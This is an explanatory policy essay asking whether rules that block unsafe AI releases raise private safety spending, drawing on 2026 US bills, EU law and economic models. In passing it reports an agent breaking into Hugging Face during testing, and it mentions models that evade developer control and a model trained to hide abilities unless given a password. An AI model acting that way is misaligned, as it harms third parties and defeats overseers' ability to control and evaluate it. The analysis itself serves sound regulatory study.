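# Can rules against releasing unsafe AI systems increase private spending on AI safety?

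## The question and the powers governments have to block a release

AI safety research tries to find and reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Researchers may test whether a model will help a stranger make a biological weapon, or study whether an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, stays within the limits its operator set. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this work in-house. Their safety investment is the money, staff and computing power they give it, and they largely choose the amount themselves.

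Some advocates of regulation claim that a government can raise safety investment with an approval rule, which forbids the release of a system until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe enough. A frontier developer may spend billions on a model, and it earns little from the model until customers can use it. If the developer can't release the model without safety evidence, it has a strong reason to pay for the research that produces that evidence. Opponents answer that such rules leave companies with less money for safety work, or shift that work towards whatever the regulator checks. Others also want more safety investment but expect liability, taxes, subsidies or public research money to do more to increase it.

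The claim combines three questions: whether total safety investment rises, whether the money goes to the right problems, and whether AI systems become safer. A rule could do well on one and badly on another.

A company's total spending on AI does not show how much it spends on safety. A bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies by their "AI-related development expenditures", a single figure that combines training and fine-tuning with security and evaluation. That total would not show whether a company had doubled its safety work or halved it. Compliance spending makes safety investment even harder to measure, because it covers meeting a rule and proving that the company has met it, whether or not the product becomes safer. If all of it is counted as safety investment, almost any rule will appear to work.

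Whether developers spend their safety money on the right problems depends on what the regulator looks for. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, government reviewers would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer facing that review has reason to move staff to work on those dangers, perhaps taking them off work on agents that escape their developer's control.

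A company can make its AI systems safer without doing any extra research. It may remove a dangerous capability, or cancel the model, and spend less on safety than before. It may also spend heavily on the right problem and fail because nobody yet knows how to solve it.

### Why a company left alone may spend too little

Economists give three reasons to expect too little safety investment from a company that follows its own interest.

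An externality is harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the company causing it does not take it into account. In July 2026, for example, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during OpenAI's internal testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Rivals can also copy safety findings for free, which economists call a spillover. If one developer publishes a training method that stops models from helping with nerve agents, its competitors can adopt the method without paying for the failed attempts that led to it.

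Developers are also racing each other, so one that holds a model back for two months of testing may lose waiting customers to a competitor.

Some invented figures show how the three combine. Suppose a test costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability), of which only $5 million would fall on the developer. The developer skips the test, even though society as a whole would gain $90 million from it. If courts made the developer pay for all of the harm, the test would be worth its cost to the developer, but not if it also caused a two-month delay that lost the developer $120 million of business to a rival. Much of that $120 million is not a loss to the world, because the rival earns it instead, but it is still a cost to the developer. And if the test does go ahead, every competitor that can use the results saves some of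 its own testing budget, while the company that paid for the test gets none of those savings.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, has behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he committed Anthropic on its own to giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops, while the other parts of his plan would need coordination across the industry and with governments. The step he committed to alone is less burdensome than slowing down. This is one executive's public position, and it doesn't show how much safety work the race prevents.

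Companies pay some attention to safety even when no law requires it. A developer that has an accident can lose customers and staff and face lawsuits, so it bears part of the harm itself. How far actual spending falls short is an empirical question. The answer affects the choice of remedy, because the three causes call for different ones. Making the company pay for harm addresses the externality, paying for shared research addresses the spillover, and requiring every competitor to wait addresses the race, at least among the competitors the law can reach.

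### The instruments

An approval rule and a suspension power can both keep an AI system off the market, but they differ in who must prove what. Under an approval rule, the company cannot sell its system until it shows that the system is safe enough, so it needs evidence about safety. A suspension power is a legal power to halt a system's release or use after a danger has come to light. The government must show the danger, and the system stays on sale until it does. A company that faces only a suspension power may therefore do better by not looking for dangers, unless the law also requires it to test its system and report what it finds. So the claim that blocking releases leads companies to fund safety research is mainly about approval rules, and experience with suspension powers is only indirect evidence for or against it.

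A safety floor is a legally required minimum level of safety, like the crash standards that cars must meet. Every approval rule needs a floor to define "safe enough", but a floor can also apply without prior approval. In that case, the company certifies its own product, and the regulator punishes the company later if the product falls short. A disclosure duty is lighter. It requires a company to publish or report what it knows, such as test results, accidents and its own safety plan, but leaves the release decision to the company. Lawmakers often add an audit duty, under which an outsider checks whether the company does what it has published.

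The remaining instruments change a company's financial incentives without forbidding anything. Liability makes a company pay the people it has harmed, a tax charges it in advance for the risk it creates, and a subsidy covers part of the cost of its safety work.

### What could stop a release in December 2026

No U.S. federal statute requires a frontier developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on developers' consent. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains that agencies devise a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. A model that scores high enough counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days with the model before sharing it with "other trusted partners",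 such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The service's researchers see gaps in this process if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the dangers. In Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, lawyers point out that developers may not learn the threshold until the government has made its decision, because the benchmark is classified.

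The order also includes a clause, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, under which nothing in the section authorises agencies to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The clause does not bind Congress, and a president can revise or repeal an executive order at any time.

The US government can nonetheless stop a model by other means. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site, reports that the government used export law to do this. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that made the models subject to export licences, according to the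 article. Export law exists to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, on grounds of national security and foreign policy. It contains no published AI safety standard that a company could try to meet by doing research.

The European Union has a power designed for blocking AI models. Its AI Act requires no approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict a model's access to the market, which is in substance a power to suspend it. The act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, so these developers cannot lawfully protect themselves by not testing for risks.

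California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 made it the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). None of the three laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

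The legal future of these state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat some of them as overridden by federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the consequences in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI act with a notice-based law before any court had ruled on the suits against the act. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

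### Five proposals for a federal power

Members of Congress have introduced four bills that would go beyond Executive Order 14409, and Anthropic has drafted a fifth. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it with Mike Lawler,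 a Republican, on 10 November. It is before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, according to MeriTalk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September, and The Standard reports that it is before one committee in each chamber. Anthropic's text was still a draft on 16 October, when Politico reported that company representatives had shown it to lawmakers.

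| Proposal | Who may block | On what test | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Both; also development and internal use |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), through its review | Whether the developer has carried out the NSA's recommendations | Before |
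| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident has occurred | After |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Both |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Computing power used in training; a separate ban on superintelligence | Before; also training |

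Gottheimer's bill comes closest to an approval rule. A developer would give the NSA, the agency responsible for electronic intelligence, access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. However, MeriTalk notes that the developer may release anyway if the government misses its deadline. Delay by the agency therefore favours the developer, whereas a strict approval rule would keep the model off the market until the agency decided. The agency would also do much of the testing itself, because Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. This has opposing effects on private research spending, since the developer has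 to pay for repairs but can leave some of the search for faults to the government.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce a suspension power that works in stages, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it lapses after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, lasts 90 days, and can continue only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the harm must come from one of three kinds of conduct by a model: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying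 out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill also contains something like a safety floor for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A more useful model could therefore carry more risk and still pass. Failing this test would not by itself halt a release, according to the summary. The case would go to the Secretary, within 72 hours, only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

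Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same thresholds but gives the Secretary's role to a judge. It lists fewer dangers: a biological weapon, a model that evades its developer's controls, or a cyberattack. Public information about the draft comes from three unnamed sources cited by Politico, as reported by CNA, though an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the outline, including the power to block dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

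The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft would bar every department other than Commerce from suspending one. A company that lost its best models for three weeks in June has an obvious interest in such a clause. The FRONTIER Act's version might not stop another export letter, because the government could say it was acting on grounds of national security rather than imminent catastrophic risk.

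Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, but only after something had gone wrong. Companies would have to keep the technical means to shut their systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. The bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model might not meet the revenue threshold, depending on whether "system" means the model or the whole product line. Broadband Breakfast points out that incidents count only if they occur outside structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, because that breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Gottheimer's review,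 which comes before release, might have missed it too, though the FRONTIER Act does cover internal use.

The Sanders and Casar bill is the most sweeping. It would freeze the training, modification and first release of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic), a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The freeze would last until the new department had its full staff and had issued safety rules. A company could not shorten it by spending more on safety, because its end depends on the department. Companies would have an incentive to produce evidence only after the freeze, and only if the department's rules required it. The sponsors offer no route to approval for superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

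As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Its sponsors had the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws stand, but ten days later she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

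Time is short for all of these bills. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again in the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", can still veto what they pass. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

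## The case that approval rules make safety research pay

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, made this argument to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He told the senators that providers in nuclear power, aviation and medicine must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before selling it, and he wanted the same principle for AI (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He said "If that's not possible, so be it" about companies that might be unable to show that their systems are safe.

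He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would exclude the systems that threaten human survival and allow the rest. In the meantime, he proposed some basic requirements. An AI system must not copy itself, break into other computers, help anyone make biological or chemical weapons, or defame real people. If a system did any of these things, its provider would have to withdraw it from the market immediately and might also pay a fine. Russell expected such rules to make developers do more research on keeping AI systems predictable and controllable.

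Withdrawal after a violation is closer to a suspension power than to an approval rule, so Russell's prediction about research did not depend on approval alone. Two months later he proposed adding a fine of 10% of the developer's annual revenue. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that this "puts the existential risk on the company". Elsewhere he has put more weight on permission before release. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) summarises a June 2026 Guardian column in which he called for licences and minimum safety standards that would apply before developers build and release frontier systems. According to a summary of his views on the Stellar Moments website, he prefers approval before deployment to fines after the harm, much as a building must pass inspection before it opens.

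Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, set out a detailed plan for an approval rule for AI. He wrote it as a Harvard undergraduate and based it on aircraft certification. A new federal agency would first authorise the training of any model above a computing threshold. While the model trained, the agency would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the agency would check the results and repeat some of the tests itself. If satisfied, the agency would set the conditions for deploying the model.

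Salvador expects developers to test more, because the agency would set a higher bar for release than a company sets for itself. He calls this "the major benefit" of approval regulation, and takes the reasoning from Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who had asked whether a regulator like the one for medicines would suit AI. He also expects developers to look for better ways to prove that a model is safe, because better proof would win approval more reliably and at lower cost. Salvador and Russell both reason from incentives, and neither estimates how much research a rule would produce.

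### A worked example

The argument has three premises:

1. A frontier developer's revenue depends on releasing its models.
2. Release depends on evidence that satisfies the regulator.
3. That evidence depends on safety research.

If all three conditions hold, each dollar a developer spends on safety research raises its chance of earning revenue from the system. Without an approval rule, the developer can earn that revenue without doing the research, so the research pays only to the extent that it reduces the company's own accident costs.

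This example uses invented numbers to show how large the difference could be. Suppose each $0.5 billion of safety spending divides the remaining risk by *e* (about 2.7), a 63% cut. Suppose also that the company expects to lose $0.6 billion to accidents if there is no rule and it spends nothing on safety.

After spending *s* billion dollars, the company expects to lose 0.6 × e^(−s/0.5) billion. It should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected losses, which happens when the expected loss has fallen to $0.5 billion. The best spend is therefore 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about $0.09 billion, which leaves 83% of the original risk in place.

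Now suppose that $10 billion of revenue depends on a regulator's approval, and that there are no accident losses. The chance of approval is 1 − e^(−s/0.5), so a company that spends nothing is sure to be refused. Its expected revenue loss from refusal is 10 × e^(−s/0.5) billion dollars. Again the company stops adding to its spending when the expected loss falls to $0.5 billion. It therefore spends 0.5 × ln(10/0.5), or about $1.5 billion, which gives it a 95% chance of approval. If the regulator's decision follows the real risk, only 5% of the original risk remains.

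In both cases the company does best to spend 0.5 × ln(stake/0.5) billion dollars on safety, where the stake is what it stands to lose, in billions of dollars, if it does no safety work. The rule raises spending because it raises the stake from $0.6 billion to $10 billion. A liability law that made the company expect $10 billion of accident losses would have the same effect, so the example gives no reason to prefer approval to liability. Salvador prefers approval because courts, Salvador argues, could not impose losses that large, since negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the model well and the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

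The example also supports what Salvador says about methods of proof. Suppose that a new testing method cuts the cost of each step from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. Under the approval rule, the company's expected revenue minus its safety spending rises from about $8.0 billion to $8.8 billion, so it would pay up to $0.8 billion to develop the method. Without the rule, it would pay only up to about $0.12 billion. With the method, the company spends $0.92 billion on each model instead of $1.5 billion, and the remaining risk is 2.5% instead of 5%. In that case, a fall in yearly safety spending would be a sign of success.

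### What the argument needs

The same formula gives the results when less money depends on approval.

| Invented case | Stake | Best safety spend | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, accident losses only | $0.6 billion | $0.09 billion | Not needed |
| All revenue needs approval | $10 billion | $1.50 billion | 95% |
| Even odds that a court strikes the rule down before release | $5 billion | $1.15 billion | 90% |
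| 80% of revenue needs no approval | $2 billion | $0.69 billion | 75% |
| A new company with little revenue | $1 billion | $0.35 billion | 50% |
| Very little revenue at stake | $0.5 billion or less | Nothing | None; the company leaves |

A developer could earn 80% of its revenue without approval by selling abroad, continuing to sell older models, or selling models that fall below the rule's threshold. Salvador's threshold is an amount of computing power, and he recognizes that it would weaken over time if it stayed fixed, because more and more capable models would fall below it and not be reviewed. He cites a forecast that a model with the capabilities expected at the threshold in 2024, when it cost over $150 million to train, would cost only $1 million to train by 2028, partly because better algorithms need less computing.

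A developer can also profit from a model it never releases, because its engineers can use the model to build the next one faster. An approval rule that covers only sales would not remove this benefit. Salvador counts secret use of this kind among the hardest problems for an approval rule, and he suggests protecting and rewarding employees who report it.

When the stake is $0.5 billion or less, even the first dollar of research brings back less than a dollar of expected revenue, so the company is better off giving up that market. Even a developer with $10 billion of sales worldwide would stop selling in the country that adopts the rule if its sales there were only $0.4 billion. It would do no extra research, and its model would remain as risky as before everywhere else. The argument is therefore much stronger for a rule in the United States or the European Union than for one in a small country.

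The company must also expect the rule to last, because it must start the research long before applying for approval. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think an American approval rule could survive a free-speech challenge in court, but an agency could not create one without new legislation from Congress. They also warn that the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. A company that gives the rule a 50% chance of surviving spends about a quarter less in the example, and one that expects Congress or the courts to remove the rule has little reason to start the research.

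#### Whether money can buy the evidence

The example assumes that half a billion dollars of research reliably cuts risk by a large amount. If each step cost $5 billion, the company would spend about $3.5 billion for an even chance of approval. If each step cost $10 billion, it would spend nothing and leave. So as the problem gets harder, spending rises and then drops to zero. This result is harder to accept for someone who supports approval rules mainly to raise research spending than for Russell, who wants to keep unsafe systems off the market and treats the extra research as a welcome side effect.

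How hard the problem is depends partly on the standard. Stellar Moments reports that Russell has suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. Companies reply that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, and he answers that regulators would not accept this excuse from a nuclear power company. His answer is a good argument about who should carry the burden of proof, but it does not show that more spending would produce the proof. Salvador, who favours approval, writes that no reliable method exists for putting a probability on most large-scale harms from AI. Companies may lack such methods because nobody has made them look, as Russell's supporters could say, but a company will pay for the search only if it expects to find something before it runs out of money or patience.

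#### Whether the evidence is about safety

A regulator can only judge what it sees, so suppose that it gives as much credit for $0.1 billion of well-prepared documents as for $0.5 billion of research. The company then does best to spend 0.1 × ln(100), or about $0.46 billion, all of it on documents. This gives it a 99% chance of approval but does not change the risk. Anyone who counted this spending as safety investment would report a fivefold increase over the $0.09 billion the company spends with no rule.

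An article in Fortune (2026) makes the related criticism that existing and proposed AI rules pay too much attention to how developers build systems and how the systems perform on tests, and too little to what happens once people use them. For example, before a high-risk system enters the EU market, its developer must document that it meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance, judged against a purpose fixed in advance. Salvador's plan would meet part of this criticism, because it adds repeated tests, incident reports and inspections after release. However, he considers two earlier steps unsolved: writing a list of requirements that together amount to safety, and designing experiments that show whether a model meets each of them. Until someone solves these, even an honest developer may spend heavily on evidence that does little to show how dangerous a model is.

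A dishonest developer may fake the evidence. Salvador gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI developer could submit one model and deploy another, or train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. Salvador proposes that the agency repeat some experiments and keep a private set of its own. He also cites Carpenter and Ezell's finding that a drug company that earns most from its newest products has a lot to lose by cheating, because it must keep returning to the regulator. Frontier AI developers are in the same position because they replace their best models at least every year. Boeing needs approval for new designs less often, and Salvador thinks this may help explain its conduct over the 737 MAX.

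### Why a company might want the rule

The worked example has only one company. Adding rivals gives supporters another argument, because a careful company loses much less business when the rule also binds its competitors. For example, the developer that stood to lose $120 million of business during a two-month test would keep most of it if its rival had to run the same test, because most of the customers would have nowhere else to go.

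Russell says that executives feel this pressure themselves. In New Delhi in February 2026, he criticised the "arms race" between AI companies (Fortune, 2026). According to Madhyamam Online's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*, he has also said that most chief executives of leading AI companies admit the danger and would like to slow down or stop, but that only Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said so in public. Outsiders cannot check his account of what these executives think.

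Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown that September.

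Both steps fit the competition argument. Anthropic made its promise to stop depend on how close its rivals were, then asked for an arrangement that would also restrain them. But the steps are weak evidence about research spending. A company can drop a pledge to pause while increasing its safety budget, and a chief executive risks little by calling for a slowdown that competitors may refuse. The February rewrite does show that a company may back out of a voluntary promise to pause when keeping it would mean falling behind, but it cannot rewrite a law in the same way.

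A national law does not bind foreign competitors, so governments can end up in the same race as companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments gain little by dropping safety rules for fear of losing to another country. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead won by removing safeguards soon disappears. Salvador also writes that no lead in AI lasts longer than a year, but he concludes that the United States may therefore be able to accept only a small delay. Abiri's argument has some force for a government thinking about security over a decade. But a company thinks about next year's sales, and it could lose a large share of them if a foreign rival has the better model for a few months. If customers can easily switch to that rival, the law does not cover enough competitors to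 remove the competitive penalty for safety.

An established developer may also support approval rules because they hurt smaller competitors more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that his company favoured licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. In the worked example, the developer with $10 billion at stake spends 15% of that sum on safety and has a 95% chance of approval, while the new company with $1 billion at stake spends 35% and has a 50% chance. After paying for safety work, the large developer can expect to keep about 80% of its revenue and the new one about 15%. The gap could be wider in practice, since Salvador notes that regulators tend to approve products from large, long-established producers faster and on less evidence.

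Salvador still thinks the harm to small companies is easy to fix. He argues that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that the government could subsidise those that struggle with the cost of approval. His own figures on falling training costs weaken the first argument. If a model at the threshold soon costs $1 million to train, many small companies will need approval unless the agency raises the threshold, which would exempt some dangerous models.

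A self-interested company can still be right that a common rule would lead companies to fund safety research. Its motives become a problem when it helps write the requirements. An established developer will prefer tests that its models already pass and its rivals' models do not. Such tests would keep competitors out but give the developer no reason to do new research.

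## The case that restrictions lower or misdirect safety spending

The argument that approval rules make safety research profitable is mainly about one developer facing one regulator. Real developers can also sell elsewhere or stop selling, and they have customers who adapt their models. Opponents say that, given these factors, a rule may add nothing to the safety work the market already pays for, shift that work to a company that does it less well, or drive companies away. They add that a rule on release does nothing about a dangerous model that is still inside the company that built it.

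### The market may already pay for safety

A travel agency can lose business if its customer chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, so the agency will pay something for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, starts from this example and works out how much safety training companies would buy if no law required any.

The mathematical model has one provider of a general-purpose AI model and several competing downstream firms that use it. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then bargain with it over fees, add training of their own, and compete for customers. Only the firms lose money when the AI causes an accident. The provider gains from safety indirectly, because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model.

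A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where *k* is the number of safety-training examples the firm adds and *n* is the number the provider used. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general examples fit a particular firm's task less well. The cost *a* would remain even with perfect training. Training can reduce the accident cost *b*, and *β* sets how quickly it falls.

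A firm keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. It stops when k + n^ρ reaches (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of an example and A measures how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises.

*A* is larger for a single firm than the matching figure for the industry as a whole, because a firm with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. The firms therefore aim for more safety than would maximise their combined profit. With five firms, β = 1, and products halfway between unrelated and identical, the formulas put their target 53% above that level. Adding more rivals lowers each firm's profits, so each firm aims for less safety.

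That result is a weaker argument against regulation than it may seem, because the level that maximises industry profit is a low standard. In the same example, the firms fall about 3% short of the level best for companies and customers together, and even that level is calculated without counting the direct harm accidents do to customers.

The provider has a weaker incentive than the firms do. It pays for its training before it negotiates the fees, and by then no firm has a reason to repay the full cost. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the provider charges a flat subscription, it keeps half the gain. With ρ = 0.5, it then uses only about a quarter of the examples that would maximise industry profit. All the firms would gain if they paid it to train more, but none does because each bargains separately.

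Suppose that the firms' target is 100 and that the provider's training is worth 40 to each of them. Safety floors would then have these effects, as long as nobody leaves the market:

| Floor | Provider's training is worth | Each firm adds | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Firms must reach 90 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Provider must supply 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Firms must reach 120 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
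| Provider must supply 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Requiring the provider to supply 80 saves five firms from each paying for work that the provider could do once. At the prices implied by the example, total safety spending falls by 14%, but the product is just as safe and the industry earns more. Someone who judged the rule only by safety spending would call it a failure.

A floor above 100 makes the product safer, but a strict floor also cuts profits. Tsoy warns that it may slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

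In the row where firms must reach 90, a firm already at 100 would still have to pay to prove it, and the model leaves out that cost. A compliance cost on every sale would lower the firm's safety target, because the firm would sell less and each improvement in safety would then save it less money. If sales fell by 10%, the target would fall by about 5%. A one-off fee would leave the target unchanged. A badly designed rule can therefore lower safety investment even at a company that stays in business.

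Supporters of approval rules can accept all of this, because Tsoy's model covers only errors that shrink steadily with more training data, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risk. The travel agency loses nothing if its AI model also helps a stranger make a nerve agent, so it won't pay extra for one that refuses. A developer also can't lose more than it owns, however many people a disaster harms. The market therefore rewards developers more for reducing everyday errors than for preventing the catastrophic dangers named in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft.

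### Companies may leave the work to someone else

A safety floor can also change how companies divide the work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with one developer and one downstream firm. In the basic version, events run as follows:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
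3. The developer raises the system's safety from zero to some level, or gives up.
4. The downstream firm raises it further, or gives up.
5. The companies share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

Each company pays for its own work, and the cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. If either company gives up, both earn nothing.

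Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, the companies split that revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives 1 per unit of final safety. With no rule, the developer stops at 0.5, where a little more safety would cost it as much as it would receive in revenue. The downstream firm makes the same calculation and adds another 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

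Now the regulator requires the downstream firm, and only that firm, to reach a safety level of 0.9, which is less than the system achieves with no rule. The developer knows that its partner must reach 0.9 to sell anything, so it does no safety work. The downstream firm adds the full 0.9 at a cost of 0.81. It earns only 0.09, which is still better than giving up, while the developer earns 0.90. The rule has therefore lowered safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

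The developer could not have done this without the rule. A downstream firm starting from zero would have stopped at 0.5, and the developer would have earned 0.5 instead of 0.75.

| Floor | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Total safety spending | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on downstream firm | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
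| 1.2 on downstream firm | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on developer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on developer, 1.2 on downstream firm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When only the downstream firm is subject to the floor of 0.9, the companies together spend 62% more on safety but achieve less of it, because one company takes all the expensive steps instead of each taking the cheap ones. Laufer and his co-authors describe this as a fall in investment, but they measure investment by the level of safety reached, not the money spent. The example is therefore evidence that a rule can misdirect safety spending, but not that it can reduce it.

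Floors of 0.6 and 1.2 make the system safer and leave both companies better off than no rule does. Each company would like the other to do more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that slightly higher floors on both companies have this effect for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share. They suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

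In the example, a floor on the downstream firm lowers safety only if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75 the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and above 1.0 the rule requires more safety than the market supplied without it. The range depends on how the companies split the revenue. If the developer received a fifth of it, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would lower safety.

The example fixes equal shares, but in the paper the companies first bargain over the shares, already knowing the floors. A downstream firm that expected to do all the work would ask for more than half, but bargaining does not remove the problem. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak downstream floor lowers safety, and their simulations with several standard bargaining rules suggest the same. A later version of the paper, from June 2025, has no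 separate bargaining stage and lets the share be either fixed or bargained. In that version, they report that safety can fall even when both companies face floors, but never when only the developer faces one.

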